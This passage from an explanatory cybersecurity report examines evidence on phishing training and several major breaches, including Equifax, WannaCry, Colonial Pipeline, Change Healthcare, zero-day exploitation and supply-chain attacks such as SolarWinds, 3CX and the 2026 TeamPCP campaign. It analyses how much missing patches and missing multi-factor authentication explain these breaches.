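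Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun made such a comparison in *Phishing in Organizations* (2022). For 15 months they sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of a large Swiss company during their normal work, and varied whether people who fell for one saw a training page. About a third of the employees clicked on a link or attachment at least once. Those who received the training were no less likely to fall for later emails and, if anything, more likely. One possible explanation is that the page made them feel that the company was looking after them. Warnings on suspicious emails did help.

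Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues ran a larger trial at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, and published it as *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to one of several kinds of embedded training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking.

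Trained employees failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of lure mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients fell for the least effective lure and about 31% for the most effective. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the annual course and how likely they were to fail.

The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. In most cases they spent a minute or less on the page, and many closed it immediately. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later tests, but they chose to complete it and were probably more careful to begin with.

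These experiments used simulated emails to test training as companies commonly deliver it, and a better course might do more. But they are the most direct evidence on whether changing ordinary employees' behaviour would prevent breaches, and the effect is far too small to support the way vendors use the 88% and 95% figures. If each of 50 recipients has a 10% chance of being fooled, and training lowers that by 1.7 percentage points, the chance that at least one gives up a password falls from 99.5% to about 98.7%.

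Lain and colleagues found more encouraging results when they gave employees a button for flagging suspicious emails. Staff kept using it throughout the study, and the first reports of a new campaign arrived within minutes. If each of 50 recipients has only a 10% chance of reporting a message, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will, and the security team can then delete the message from everyone else's mailbox.

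## What happened in major breaches through missing patches and missing multi-factor authentication?

In five of the most damaging attacks of the past decade, the victims lacked a standard control at the point of entry. Equifax and the victims of WannaCry were missing a patch, while Colonial Pipeline, customers of the data company Snowflake, and Change Healthcare were missing multi-factor authentication (MFA). Auditors, legislators and investigators have described these cases in unusual detail, so we can check how much the missing control explains.

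### Equifax and the server that nobody patched

Equifax, which collects data on people's borrowing and sells credit reports, ran a web portal where people could dispute errors in their reports. The portal used Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications. In March 2017 a US government team issued an alert about a flaw in Struts that let outsiders run commands on a server. Two days later, unidentified people scanning for the flaw found it on the portal, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. They got in and confirmed that they could run commands, but took no data.

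The theft began on 13 May, in what Equifax officials described as a separate incident. From the portal, the attackers searched other systems and found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to reach 48 databases unrelated to the three behind the portal. They ran about 9,000 queries, 265 of which returned personal data, according to the congressional report quoted by Tech Monitor. They then sent the data out in small batches over encrypted connections.

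Equifax had a device for inspecting network traffic, but it could not examine encrypted traffic because its digital certificate had expired. GAO puts the expiry about ten months before the breach, while the congressional report says the device had been inactive for 19 months. On 29 July 2017 an administrator replaced the certificate during routine checks and then noticed signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the portal offline the next day. The attack had lasted about 76 days.

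The number of victims eventually reached 148 million, or 56% of American adults, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018). The attackers got many victims' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which are hard to change. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million, according to EPIC's *Equifax Data Breach*. The US Department of Justice later charged four members of China's military with the theft, so this was probably another case of a state breaking in by mundane means.

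The House committee called the Equifax breach "entirely preventable", as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*. A patch released about two months before the theft began would have stopped it, and Equifax had tried to install that patch. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the company's security team ordered staff to patch vulnerable systems within 48 hours. But GAO found that the alert went to an out-of-date mailing list and never reached the people responsible for the portal. A scan of the network a week later also missed the flaw there.

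Equifax therefore needed an accurate list of its systems and of who maintained each one, and telling it to patch faster would not have helped much. Even the 48-hour deadline left little margin, because the first intruders found the portal within two days of the alert. If they had left a back door, installing the patch afterwards would not have removed it.

Staff missed the attack for weeks while the device had no valid certificate and noticed it once the device worked again, so a valid certificate in May would probably have prevented much of the theft even without the patch. Equifax also told GAO that it had failed to separate its databases from one another, had left passwords unencrypted and had set no limit on the number of queries. These failures all affected what the attackers could do after they got in.

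Most of this account comes from Equifax officials and a consultant the company hired, and GAO did not test the company's controls itself. Equifax had some reason to describe the breach as a series of specific faults it had since repaired. According to Crowell & Moring, the House committee's staff, who interviewed former employees, also blamed unclear lines of authority in the company's IT management.

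### WannaCry and the leaked government exploit

WannaCry was ransomware that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation, so it could spread between computers without anybody opening an email. On 12 May 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes its effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which was not a specific target.

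WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. At least 46 more trusts reported disruption. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. Staff couldn't open patient records or send test results, and five trusts had to divert emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to patients, and none paid the ransom. The Department of Health later estimated the cost at about £92 million.

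Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, and the NHS's technology body, NHS Digital, had sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which the patch covered. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Some of the XP devices were medical devices such as MRI scanners, which only the manufacturers could update. A trust could have isolated them from its network, though staff might then have had to move information by hand. The auditors also found that properly managed firewalls would have protected an organisation whether or not it had patched.

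In a statement reproduced in the ICO's *NHS cyber attack*, Amyas Morse, head of the National Audit Office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security practice could have prevented. He was right about the defence, but the attack used a sophisticated exploit, EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and kept secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft's patch. An attack with EternalBlue was therefore exotic until March but had become mundane by the time WannaCry spread in May. WannaCry's creators needed much less skill because the NSA had done the hardest part. NotPetya, a destructive attack the following month, used the same exploit.

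This complicates the advice that only the few organisations spies care about need to worry about exotic capabilities. A secret exploit can leak, and then anyone can use it against organisations that are slow to patch. NHS trusts had eight weeks between the first alert and the attack. An organisation patching at Verizon's 2025 median of 43 days would have finished about two weeks before the attack, but many others would have been too late.

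The claim that a patch would have stopped the attack is strongest for WannaCry, because it was an automatic program that depended on one flaw and had no operator inside each hospital to try something else. At Equifax, the human attackers could have looked for another way in if the portal had been closed to them.

### Three logins without a second proof

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the north-eastern United States, discovered that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted its business systems. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified a month later that the attackers had probably used an old VPN profile "that was not intended to be in use" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). The profile required only a password. Blount said the password was complicated, "not a Colonial123-type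 password" (Dark Reading, *Colonial Pipeline CEO*), but a complicated password gives no protection once an attacker has it.

The attackers stole nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours before locking the systems. But the fuel shortage came from Colonial's decision to disconnect the systems that operate the pipeline so that the attackers could not reach them. This stopped the supply of about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. Drivers bought petrol in a panic, and many stations ran out. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, and the Department of Justice later recovered 63.7 of them.

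The shutdown may well have been the right decision, given what Colonial knew, but it meant that the harm depended partly on how confident the company was that an intruder in its business systems could not reach the pipeline. Similarly, in the NHS, most of the disrupted trusts were not locked out. Some of these had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice came too late.

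At the hearing, Senator Rob Portman described MFA as a very basic practice, while the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, spoke of "sophisticated, harmful, and growing attacks". Portman's description better fits how the attackers got in. Either MFA or deleting the profile would have stopped anyone who had only the password. But Colonial did not know how the attackers had obtained the password. If they had tricked an employee into revealing it in a live exchange, they might also have gotten a code from the employee's phone.

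The Snowflake thefts of 2024 involved even fewer steps. The attackers logged in to Snowflake customers' accounts with passwords that infostealers had collected, in some cases as early as 2020. Mandiant, which investigated, found that the affected accounts lacked MFA and that many of the passwords had not been changed for years. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that might have been exposed.

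At Equifax, the attackers had to move from a web portal to the valuable databases, but a Snowflake account gave direct access to the data, so separating internal networks would not have helped. AT&T, one of the victims, told investors that the thieves had copied records of calls and texts for nearly all of its mobile customers, covering about six months of 2022. The records did not include the content of the calls or texts. US prosecutors later charged two men, alleging that they had extorted at least $2.5 million from victims.

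Responsibility for the missing MFA is less clear here than at Colonial. The customers could have changed old passwords and limited the networks from which people could log in. But Snowflake had left MFA largely to individual users, and it announced a simple way for a customer's administrators to require it of everyone only in July 2024, after the thefts. A supplier that makes MFA compulsory protects all its customers, including those whose administrators never think about it.

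The attack on Change Healthcare did more damage than either of these. Change, part of UnitedHealth Group, handles claims and payments between American insurers, pharmacies, doctors and hospitals. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress in May 2024 that on 12 February criminals had used stolen credentials to enter a portal for remote access to staff desktops, which did not have MFA. They moved through the network, copied data, and ran ransomware nine days later.

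UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to keep the attack from spreading. Pharmacies then struggled to process prescriptions, and many hospitals and doctors went weeks without normal payments. The attack also locked Change's backups, which made recovery much slower. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, part of the roughly $3 billion in costs that it attributed to the attack in 2024. It later estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people.

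Witty said that company policy required MFA on internet-facing systems, but UnitedHealth had bought Change in 2022 and was still updating its older technology. Colonial's VPN profile and the test account in the Microsoft intrusion were also leftovers, and Equifax had ordered a patch but never applied it to the portal. Each organisation already accepted the need for the control, or at least used it elsewhere, but had missed a system. An attacker needs only one such gap, so even 99% coverage can leave a company open to a major breach. Most of these victims would probably have answered yes to a survey asking whether they "use MFA".

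Simple attacks did so much harm in these cases because the damage depended much more on what the victim controlled than on how sophisticated the break-in was. Colonial and Change each provided a service that large parts of the country relied on and could not quickly replace, and Equifax held data on most American adults.

### How much do famous cases prove?

All five cases became famous because the damage was so great. They show that attackers who get in by mundane means can cause a catastrophe, but not how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would require the number of organisations that had the same gaps and came to no harm, which post-mortems almost never include.

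The NHS is a partial exception. Before WannaCry, NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. WannaCry locked 34 of the 236 trusts in England out of their devices, so at least 54 of the trusts that had failed inspection were not locked out. An investigator who looked only at the infected trusts would have found poor security in every one, and might have concluded that poor security made infection almost certain.

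Luck accounts for some of the difference. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher activated a kill switch, a mechanism in WannaCry that stopped it from locking devices. Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in two regions of England. NHS England thought this was because WannaCry had reached those regions earlier in the day, not because their security was worse. The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between infection and the health regulator's rating of a trust's leadership. Those ratings had not focused on computer security, so this is weak evidence that management made no difference.

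Hindsight makes it harder to judge what the victims should have done. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than people who did not know did. Somebody reading about Equifax knows that the Struts alert was the important one, but Equifax's administrators saw it among the other alerts a large company receives. NHS Digital issued 39 alerts between March and May 2017, and in April a hospital's IT manager had no way of knowing which would matter most. Installing a patch also takes staff time and can interrupt equipment that doctors are using.

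But some of this was foreseeable. NHS Digital had marked its alerts about the Windows flaw as critical. The government had told trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from Windows XP, and two reviews in July 2016 had warned that cyber attacks could cut off access to patient records. The health department did not publish its formal response until July 2017, two months after WannaCry. It also had no formal way of checking whether trusts had acted on the alerts, and NHS Digital had no power to make them act. On the day of the attack, NHS England and NHS Digital set up a system for checking and asked trusts to reply by midnight.

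## How often are zero-days used, by whom and against whom?

Equifax and the NHS both had about two months in which installing a patch would have protected them, but victims of a zero-day are attacked before a patch is available.

Google's threat intelligence group counts the zero-days used in attacks each year. Charrier and colleagues found 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021 and was lower before that.

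Google's count of 90 flaws can't be compared directly with the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's latest data, because Verizon counts victims and one flaw can produce many of them.

### What Google counts

Google's total includes each distinct flaw that became public in 2025 and was exploited before a patch came out. A flaw used against a single diplomat's phone adds one to the total, as does a flaw used against a hundred companies. The total excludes zero-days that nobody has detected, and Google may revise its figures as investigators discover older attacks.

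The total isn't a count of attacks either, because some attacks need several flaws. To take over a modern phone, an attacker might need a chain of three: one to run code in the browser, one to escape the sandbox that isolates the browser, and one to control the operating system. A single command injection flaw may be enough to take over a business firewall. Google counted 15 zero-days in mobile operating systems in 2025, which would amount to only five ways of breaking into a phone if every chain used three. The count was 9 the year before. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the rise to longer chains, and part to researchers recovering whole chains where they had previously found only fragments.

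### Who uses them

Google could link only some of the 90 zero-days to a particular user. Among those, commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, and their customers together accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups did, for the first time since Google began tracking. Many of the customers are governments, so the change may mean that more governments are buying zero-days, rather than that governments are using fewer.

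Among state espionage groups, those linked to China used the most zero-days in 2025, at least 10, compared with five in 2024 and 12 in 2023. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. These counts are small enough that a few discoveries can change them sharply from year to year, so the changes are weak evidence of a trend.

Financially motivated groups used nine zero-days, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. Two of the nine reportedly led to ransomware. Criminals use far fewer zero-days than spies and spyware vendors combined, but counting flaws probably understates criminals' share of the victims, because extortion groups try to reach as many companies as they can, while spyware customers tend to target particular people.

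Several groups may also exploit the same secret flaw at once. In July 2025 a group that overlaps with the Russian criminals known as Evil Corp began spreading malware through a zero-day, CVE-2025-8088. (A CVE number is the standard public identifier for a flaw.) Google found signs that other attackers were exploiting the flaw around the same time, including a suspected second Russian group that does both crime and espionage. Charrier and colleagues also think that Chinese espionage groups have become better at sharing exploits with one another. Previously, only the best-resourced groups had them.

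### Which products they target

Of the 90 zero-days, 43 were in products made for organisations, the highest number and share Google has recorded. About half of these were in security and networking products. Fourteen were in edge devices, such as VPN gateways, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet.

Edge devices and security appliances attract attackers because outsiders can reach them and they have privileged access to the network behind them. Most also can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups targeted them.

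The other 47 were in products for individual users. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of all zero-days, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser makers' defences are working, though they also think attackers have become better at hiding.

Some intruders steal material that helps them find new zero-days. In one campaign that Google links to China, attackers broke into technology companies and sought intellectual property, possibly including source code. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* describes a similar case at F5, a maker of networking products. A state-backed intruder had long-term access to the company's development systems and took source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities. With that information, an attacker can skip much of the search for flaws, and every customer of the company becomes a possible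 target.

### One flaw and a hundred victims

The theft of data from users of Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies and universities use to manage their finances and operations, shows how much harm one flaw can do. Investigators found suspicious activity dating from 10 July 2025, about a month before the first confirmed exploitation. In late September, executives at many organisations received emails from somebody who claimed to belong to CL0P and to have stolen their data. Hylender and colleagues report that the campaign hit more than 100 organisations, many of them in education.

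The main flaw let anyone who could reach the software over the network run code on it without logging in, so MFA did not stop attackers. For the first weeks there was also no patch. The documents were in the application, so the thieves had little need to move through the rest of the network, where somebody might have noticed them. Mandiant is slightly more cautious about the timing than Charrier and colleagues, and says only that the August exploitation "may constitute" the use of a zero-day.

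CL0P has repeatedly used zero-days for extortion. In 2023 it exploited MOVEit, a program for transferring files between organisations. In late 2024 a suspected part of FIN11, the criminal group most closely associated with the CL0P name, exploited a similar product from Cleo. Google has seen FIN11 or related groups use zero-days in four of the last five years. Mandiant says they usually exploit a zero-day in widely used business software, then send extortion demands weeks later.

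If a zero-day cost a group $500,000 to find or buy, it would be expensive to use against one ordinary company, but across 100 victims the cost would be $5,000 each. Four payments at the median ransom in Verizon's 2025 data, $139,875, would cover the $500,000.

A university with no secrets worth stealing was therefore at risk in 2025 if it ran Oracle's software on a server that outsiders could reach. The risk depended on which products it used and hardly at all on whether attackers had singled it out.

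### Before and after the patch

The flaw that tops Mandiant's list for 2025 was in SAP NetWeaver, a platform on which large companies run business software. A component that accepted file uploads did not check whether the sender had permission. An attacker could upload a web shell, a small program for controlling a server through ordinary web requests, and use it later.

At least four groups probably exploited this flaw, CVE-2025-31324, before SAP issued a patch in April 2025. Google tracked six more groups that exploited it after the patch, several with suspected links to China. In Mandiant's cases, the intruders mostly established a foothold and looked around. Hylender and colleagues name the ransomware group Qilin among those who exploited the flaw weeks before it became public.

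Attacks on a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents, followed the same pattern. At least two groups exploited it before the patches of 20 and 21 July 2025, and at least three more did so afterwards. One group used SharePoint flaws to install ransomware.

In both cases, about 60% of the known groups began attacking when a patch already existed, so by the convention used here their attacks were mundane. Mandiant doesn't give the number of victims for each group, so these figures don't show what share of victims prompt patching would have saved. The early groups may have broken into hundreds of servers and the later ones into a handful, or the other way round.

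More groups can exploit a flaw after a patch is released because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed, and researchers often publish explanations. Charrier and colleagues report that the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread exploitation by multiple groups is shrinking. Defenders have not sped up to match. In Verizon's data, 60% to 70% of detected instances of flaws in the KEV catalogue were still open after a week, and this share barely changed over several years.

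Researchers call the interval between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation the time-to-exploit. For a zero-day the number is negative. An average can also be negative, which is easy to misread as meaning that patching is usually too late. Imagine ten flaws, of which attackers exploit two 60 days before the patch and the other eight 8 days after it. The average is

(2 × (−60) + 8 × 8) / 10 = −5.6 days,

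yet an organisation that always patched within a week would have been in time for eight of the ten. The average also records only the first attack on each flaw. The six groups that came late to SAP NetWeaver would make no difference to it.

### Why old flaws also dominate some lists

The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most in 2025 were all new that year, but Verizon's data seem to show that attackers still rely on older ones. Of the 1,526 flaws in the KEV catalogue in February 2026, 991 showed some exploitation activity in the previous 12 months. Hylender and colleagues classed nearly half of those as persistent, meaning that they detected activity on an average of 96% of days. About 80% of the persistent flaws received CVE numbers before 2024, so organisations had had roughly two years to patch them.

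These findings are compatible because they use different units:

| Source | What it counts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Charrier and colleagues | Distinct flaws | Attackers exploited 90 before a patch |
| Mandiant | Flaws, ranked by how often they appeared in its investigations | The top three all began as zero-days |
| *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, KEV analysis | Flaws, grouped by how often they showed exploitation activity | 80% of the persistent ones date from before 2024 |
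| *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, ranking of first steps | Breaches | Exploitation began 31%, with zero-days and known flaws combined |

Suppose criminals' automated scanners try ten old flaws every day, but few vulnerable machines remain, so each flaw leads to only two breaches a year. In one month of the same year, a new zero-day leads to 100 breaches. The old flaws make up ten of the eleven exploited flaws and nearly all of the daily activity, but only 20 of the year's 120 breaches.

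The 80% figure has other limits. The activity presumably includes many attempts that failed. The catalogue also accumulates old entries, so old flaws could dominate the persistent group even if attackers had no preference for them. Testing for a preference would require knowing what share of the whole catalogue dates from before 2024. And some of the old flaws may have been zero-days when attackers first used them.

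Even so, attackers still get into networks through old flaws. Some of the access brokers' offers that Verizon examined relied on ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two well-known sets of flaws in Microsoft's email server. Most of these offers appeared two to three years after the flaws became public. Some attackers use both new and old flaws. Mandiant's list of 2025 campaigns links the group that spread ransomware through the new SharePoint flaws to two flaws from 2023 as well.

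Defenders who cannot patch everything can prioritise old flaws partly by how recently attackers used them. Hylender and colleagues modelled six years of data on about 1,000 flaws, recording for each day how long a flaw had gone unexploited and whether attackers exploited it again in the next 30 days. The chance of exploitation roughly halved after 30 days without any, halved again after 90 days, and again after around nine months. After about a year, a flaw was no more likely to be exploited than one that nobody had ever exploited. Other things being equal, a five-year-old flaw that attackers used last week is therefore more urgent than a one-year-old flaw they have not used for months. The pattern depends on attackers having limited time to build and maintain exploits, which AI tools could change.

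### How much of the 31% is zero-day?

Verizon's headline figure, that exploitation began 31% of breaches, includes both zero-days and flaws for which a patch was already available, so it does not measure failure to patch. The report's wording sometimes obscures this. In the section on small businesses, for example, Hylender and colleagues refer to "unpatched vulnerabilities in edge devices", but a zero-day is also unpatched.

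A rough calculation can narrow the range. Exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 31% of Verizon's 20,023 breaches, or about 6,200. For half of those to come from zero-days, Google's 43 zero-days in organisations' products would need an average of about 72 victims each in Verizon's data. That is possible, since the Oracle campaign alone had more than 100 victims and, according to Verizon's review of the year, zero-days in SharePoint and in Ivanti's VPN product each opened hundreds of networks to attackers. But most zero-days probably have far fewer victims. If five of the 43 had 200 victims each and the other 38 had ten each, zero-days would account for 1,380 breaches, or about 22% of the exploitation cases.

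Those victim numbers are guesses, and the two datasets cover slightly different periods. Verizon's begins in November 2024, so it may include victims of the Cleo campaign. Verizon also collects extortion cases in bulk, which probably raises the share of zero-days.

Verizon's review of the year cites an analysis, without naming its source, in which attackers had exploited 29% of KEV flaws before public disclosure. This again counts flaws, and disclosure and patching don't always happen on the same day. In Mandiant's data, the malicious program from the Oracle campaign appeared in 3.2% of investigations, while exploits were the first way in for 32% of cases with a known vector. That campaign alone could account for at least a tenth of Mandiant's exploit cases, and SAP NetWeaver and SharePoint would add more.

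The earlier estimate that mundane attacks begin about half of breaches assumed that half of the exploitation cases were zero-days. If *z* is the actual share, the mundane total is at least the 35% that began with deception or credential abuse plus the rest of exploitation:

35% + 31% × (1 − *z*).

If zero-days make up 22% of exploitation, the total for mundane attacks is about 59%, and if they make up 75%, it is about 43%. Mundane attacks remain a majority as long as the zero-day share is below about 52%. The available evidence makes that likely, but to confirm it Verizon would have to record whether a patch existed on the day of each break-in.

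## What damage have rare supply-chain intrusions done?

The group that exploited the Oracle zero-day still had to attack each of its 100 or more victims separately. An attacker who controls a supplier can use the supplier's systems for much of that work.

On 2 November 2026 an attacker uploaded fake updates for cPGuard, a security program for web hosting servers, to the storage its maker uses to distribute updates. According to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026), about 2,950 customer servers installed a fake update in little more than an hour and ran it with full administrator rights. It collected password hashes and login keys and left a back door. Nobody had to click on anything, and prompt updating, normally good advice, made a server more likely to install the fake.

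Suppliers have this reach because customers let the supplier's software update itself, give it wide privileges and trust files from the supplier's servers. Online backup and sales tools also often hold keys to their customers' data, so a thief who steals those keys can get the data without sending the customers any software.

A supply-chain intrusion can reach many victims without doing great damage. On 16 November 2026 a hacker used a flaw in Optimizely, a service for testing versions of web pages, to put malicious code on at least 178 popular websites for about 16 hours (Cimpanu, 2026, *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites*). By that evening the attacker's wallets had collected only about $7,040 in cryptocurrency (Under30CEO, *Supply Chain Attack Hits 178 Sites Through Optimizely Scripts*), although nobody knew how many payment card numbers the code had also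 copied.

### NotPetya and the $10 billion estimate

NotPetya began with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Attackers put a back door into its updates and used it on 27 June 2017 to release malware that looked like ransomware but left victims no way to recover their files by paying. The US and UK governments blamed Russia's military.

Tampering with the updates was exotic, but NotPetya then spread inside each network by mundane means. It used the EternalBlue exploit, for which Microsoft had issued a patch three months earlier, and it extracted passwords from one computer's memory and tried them on others. A fully patched computer could still be infected if an administrator had used the same password on an infected one. The attackers also got into M.E.Doc partly by mundane means. Cisco's Talos team, which investigated, found that they had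 logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen credentials.

The usual damage estimate of $10 billion comes from Andy Greenberg's 2018 Wired article, *The Untold Story of NotPetya*. Greenberg attributes it to a White House assessment, which the former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to him, but the White House did not publish a calculation. Greenberg also lists losses that six large companies reported, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The six losses total about $2.3 billion. The remainder may well be real, because thousands of smaller victims had no investors to report to, but outsiders can't check it.

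By Greenberg's account, Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa at the request of a local finance executive. That was enough for NotPetya to reach Maersk's worldwide network, where it wiped nearly all the servers that controlled logins. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and Maersk used its data to rebuild the rest.

### SolarWinds and the victims who did not use it

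In 2020, SolarWinds shipped updates containing a back door to customers of Orion, its program for monitoring computer networks. The same Russian intelligence service that later guessed the password to Microsoft's test account had placed a program on the system where SolarWinds built Orion. Whenever a build started, the program swapped one source file for an altered copy, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result as genuine. On a customer's server, the back door waited for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, which made its activity harder to trace to the update.

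SolarWinds told regulators in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed a tampered version of its software. The attackers followed up on very few of them. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a White House security official, put the campaign's victims at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, equal to about 0.6% of the 18,000 maximum. The attackers were after particular secrets, and every extra intrusion increased the risk of detection.

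Brandon Wales, then acting head of CISA, told the Wall Street Journal in January 2021 that about 30% of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. If the 30% also held for Neuberger's total of about 109, roughly 33 victims had no direct link to SolarWinds and 76 did. CISA found that the attackers had got into some networks by guessing passwords or using badly secured administrator accounts, so even the campaign most often cited as an exotic attack used mundane methods against some victims. Some of the 33 may not have been mundane cases, because the attackers also abused cloud resellers' access to their customers.

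A standard measure could also have limited the damage among Orion's users. Wales later told a senator that a firewall blocking Orion's outgoing internet connections would have neutralised the back door, but that not every organisation could have done this. Orion's privileges also mattered because administrators often gave it powerful accounts on the machines it monitored.

### How one intrusion led to another at 3CX

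In 2023 attackers tampered with the desktop app of 3CX, which made telephone software used by about 600,000 companies. Mandiant traced the intrusion to an earlier one, in which hackers with links to North Korea had put a back door into the copy of X_TRADER, a discontinued program for trading futures, on its maker's website. A 3CX employee installed the program on his personal computer. The hackers took his work credentials from that computer, entered 3CX's network through its VPN, and eventually reached the systems on which the company built its app.

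Both acts of tampering were exotic, but the attackers got from the first to the second through credential abuse that started on an employee's home computer, as in thousands of ordinary ransomware cases. Stronger checks on remote logins might have stopped the attack at that point. As with SolarWinds, the attackers were selective. The security company Kaspersky found their more capable back door on fewer than ten machines and saw a particular interest in cryptocurrency firms.

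### Stolen keys to other companies' data

In the Salesloft Drift campaign of August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool, and used them to get into its customers' Salesforce accounts. A program presenting one of these tokens gets in without a password or an MFA code, so the attackers did not need to tamper with any software. They also searched the data they copied for more passwords and keys. Google's investigators estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

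A similar theft followed in October 2026. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* describes how hackers used a ConnectWise backup service's stolen credentials to enter more than 300 organisations. The service had permission to read email and files and to change customers' company directories. In one case the attackers made the service's account a global administrator and used it to add their own credentials to two other applications. They set those credentials to expire in 2028, so disabling the backup service would not have shut them out.

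The standard defences against this mundane technique are narrow permissions and short expiry dates. Customers can review what a connected tool is allowed to do. MFA for staff would not have helped much in either case, because the attackers abused a login that belonged to a program.

### Shai-Hulud and the largest case of 2026

JavaScript developers build much of their software from packages downloaded from a public registry called npm. In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, the worm stole a developer's publishing token, listed every package the token could change, added malicious code to each one and published them again. Anyone who installed one of those packages could have their own tokens stolen, which gave the worm more packages to infect. Its spread depended on tokens that stayed valid long enough to steal and could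 change many packages at once.

The series of attacks by a criminal group called TeamPCP appears to be the largest supply-chain case of 2026 by number of victims. In March the group covertly tampered with Trivy, a program that checks software for vulnerabilities, and within nine days it had moved on to several other developer tools, including LiteLLM, which connects software to AI models. Researchers cited in Help Net Security's *TeamPCP’s attack spree slows, but threat escalates with ransomware pivot* (2026) traced the whole chain to one credential, which the group had kept from an earlier compromise of Trivy and which should have been cancelled.

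TeamPCP also claimed a new wave of Shai-Hulud in May 2026, the first that did not begin with a stolen credential. The target was TanStack, a popular family of web development packages. TanStack let outsiders propose changes to its code, and a misconfigured process for testing these proposals let them write to a shared store of temporary files. The attackers left malicious code in that store. Eight hours later, TanStack's release process loaded the code, which took a short-lived token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions across 42 packages.

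The malicious packages carried valid certificates of origin, which are meant to show that a package came from the project's official build process. The certificates were accurate, because that process had built the packages. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes a researcher who called such valid certificates a first for an npm worm. Replacing long-lived tokens with short-lived ones had removed one mundane weakness, but the attackers exploited a misconfiguration instead.

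Estimates of the harm vary. In August 2026, Australian police charged two men over the attacks. The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* gives the police figures: more than 1,000 organisations compromised, more than 500,000 credentials exposed, and clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* qualifies the victim count and the costs with "potentially". Cluley (2026), in *Shai-Hulud hackers*, cites a count by the security company CloudSEK of more than 2,500 organisations that lost secrets through LiteLLM alone. Much of the gap may exist because an organisation can lose a secret without suffering an intrusion. Some of the harm could come later, because thieves can use a stolen password until its owner changes it. By the end of March, one ransomware attack using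 credentials from TeamPCP had already been confirmed.

A single victim can lose more money than that. In February 2025 attackers compromised Safe{Wallet}, the software that the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used to approve transfers. Staff signed what they thought was a routine transaction, and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, according to Kaspersky's *The most notable supply-chain attacks of 2025*. The even larger theft of about $6.34 billion from Binance in October 2026 does not seem to have been a supply-chain attack. The exchange's preliminary account, reported in Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*, describes a tampered installation file and a fake job interview, but no compromised supplier.

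### What the 48% figure counts

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. This category, which is much wider than intrusions like SolarWinds, covers three kinds of relationship with a supplier:

- **The victim runs the supplier's software.** This includes back doors like the one in Orion, but also any break-in through an ordinary vulnerability in a product the victim bought.
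- **The supplier stores the victim's data.** The attacker may breach the supplier itself, or may simply log in with the customer's stolen password, as happened to Snowflake's customers.
- **The supplier has a connection into the victim's systems.** The attacker breaks into the supplier and uses its connection or its credentials.

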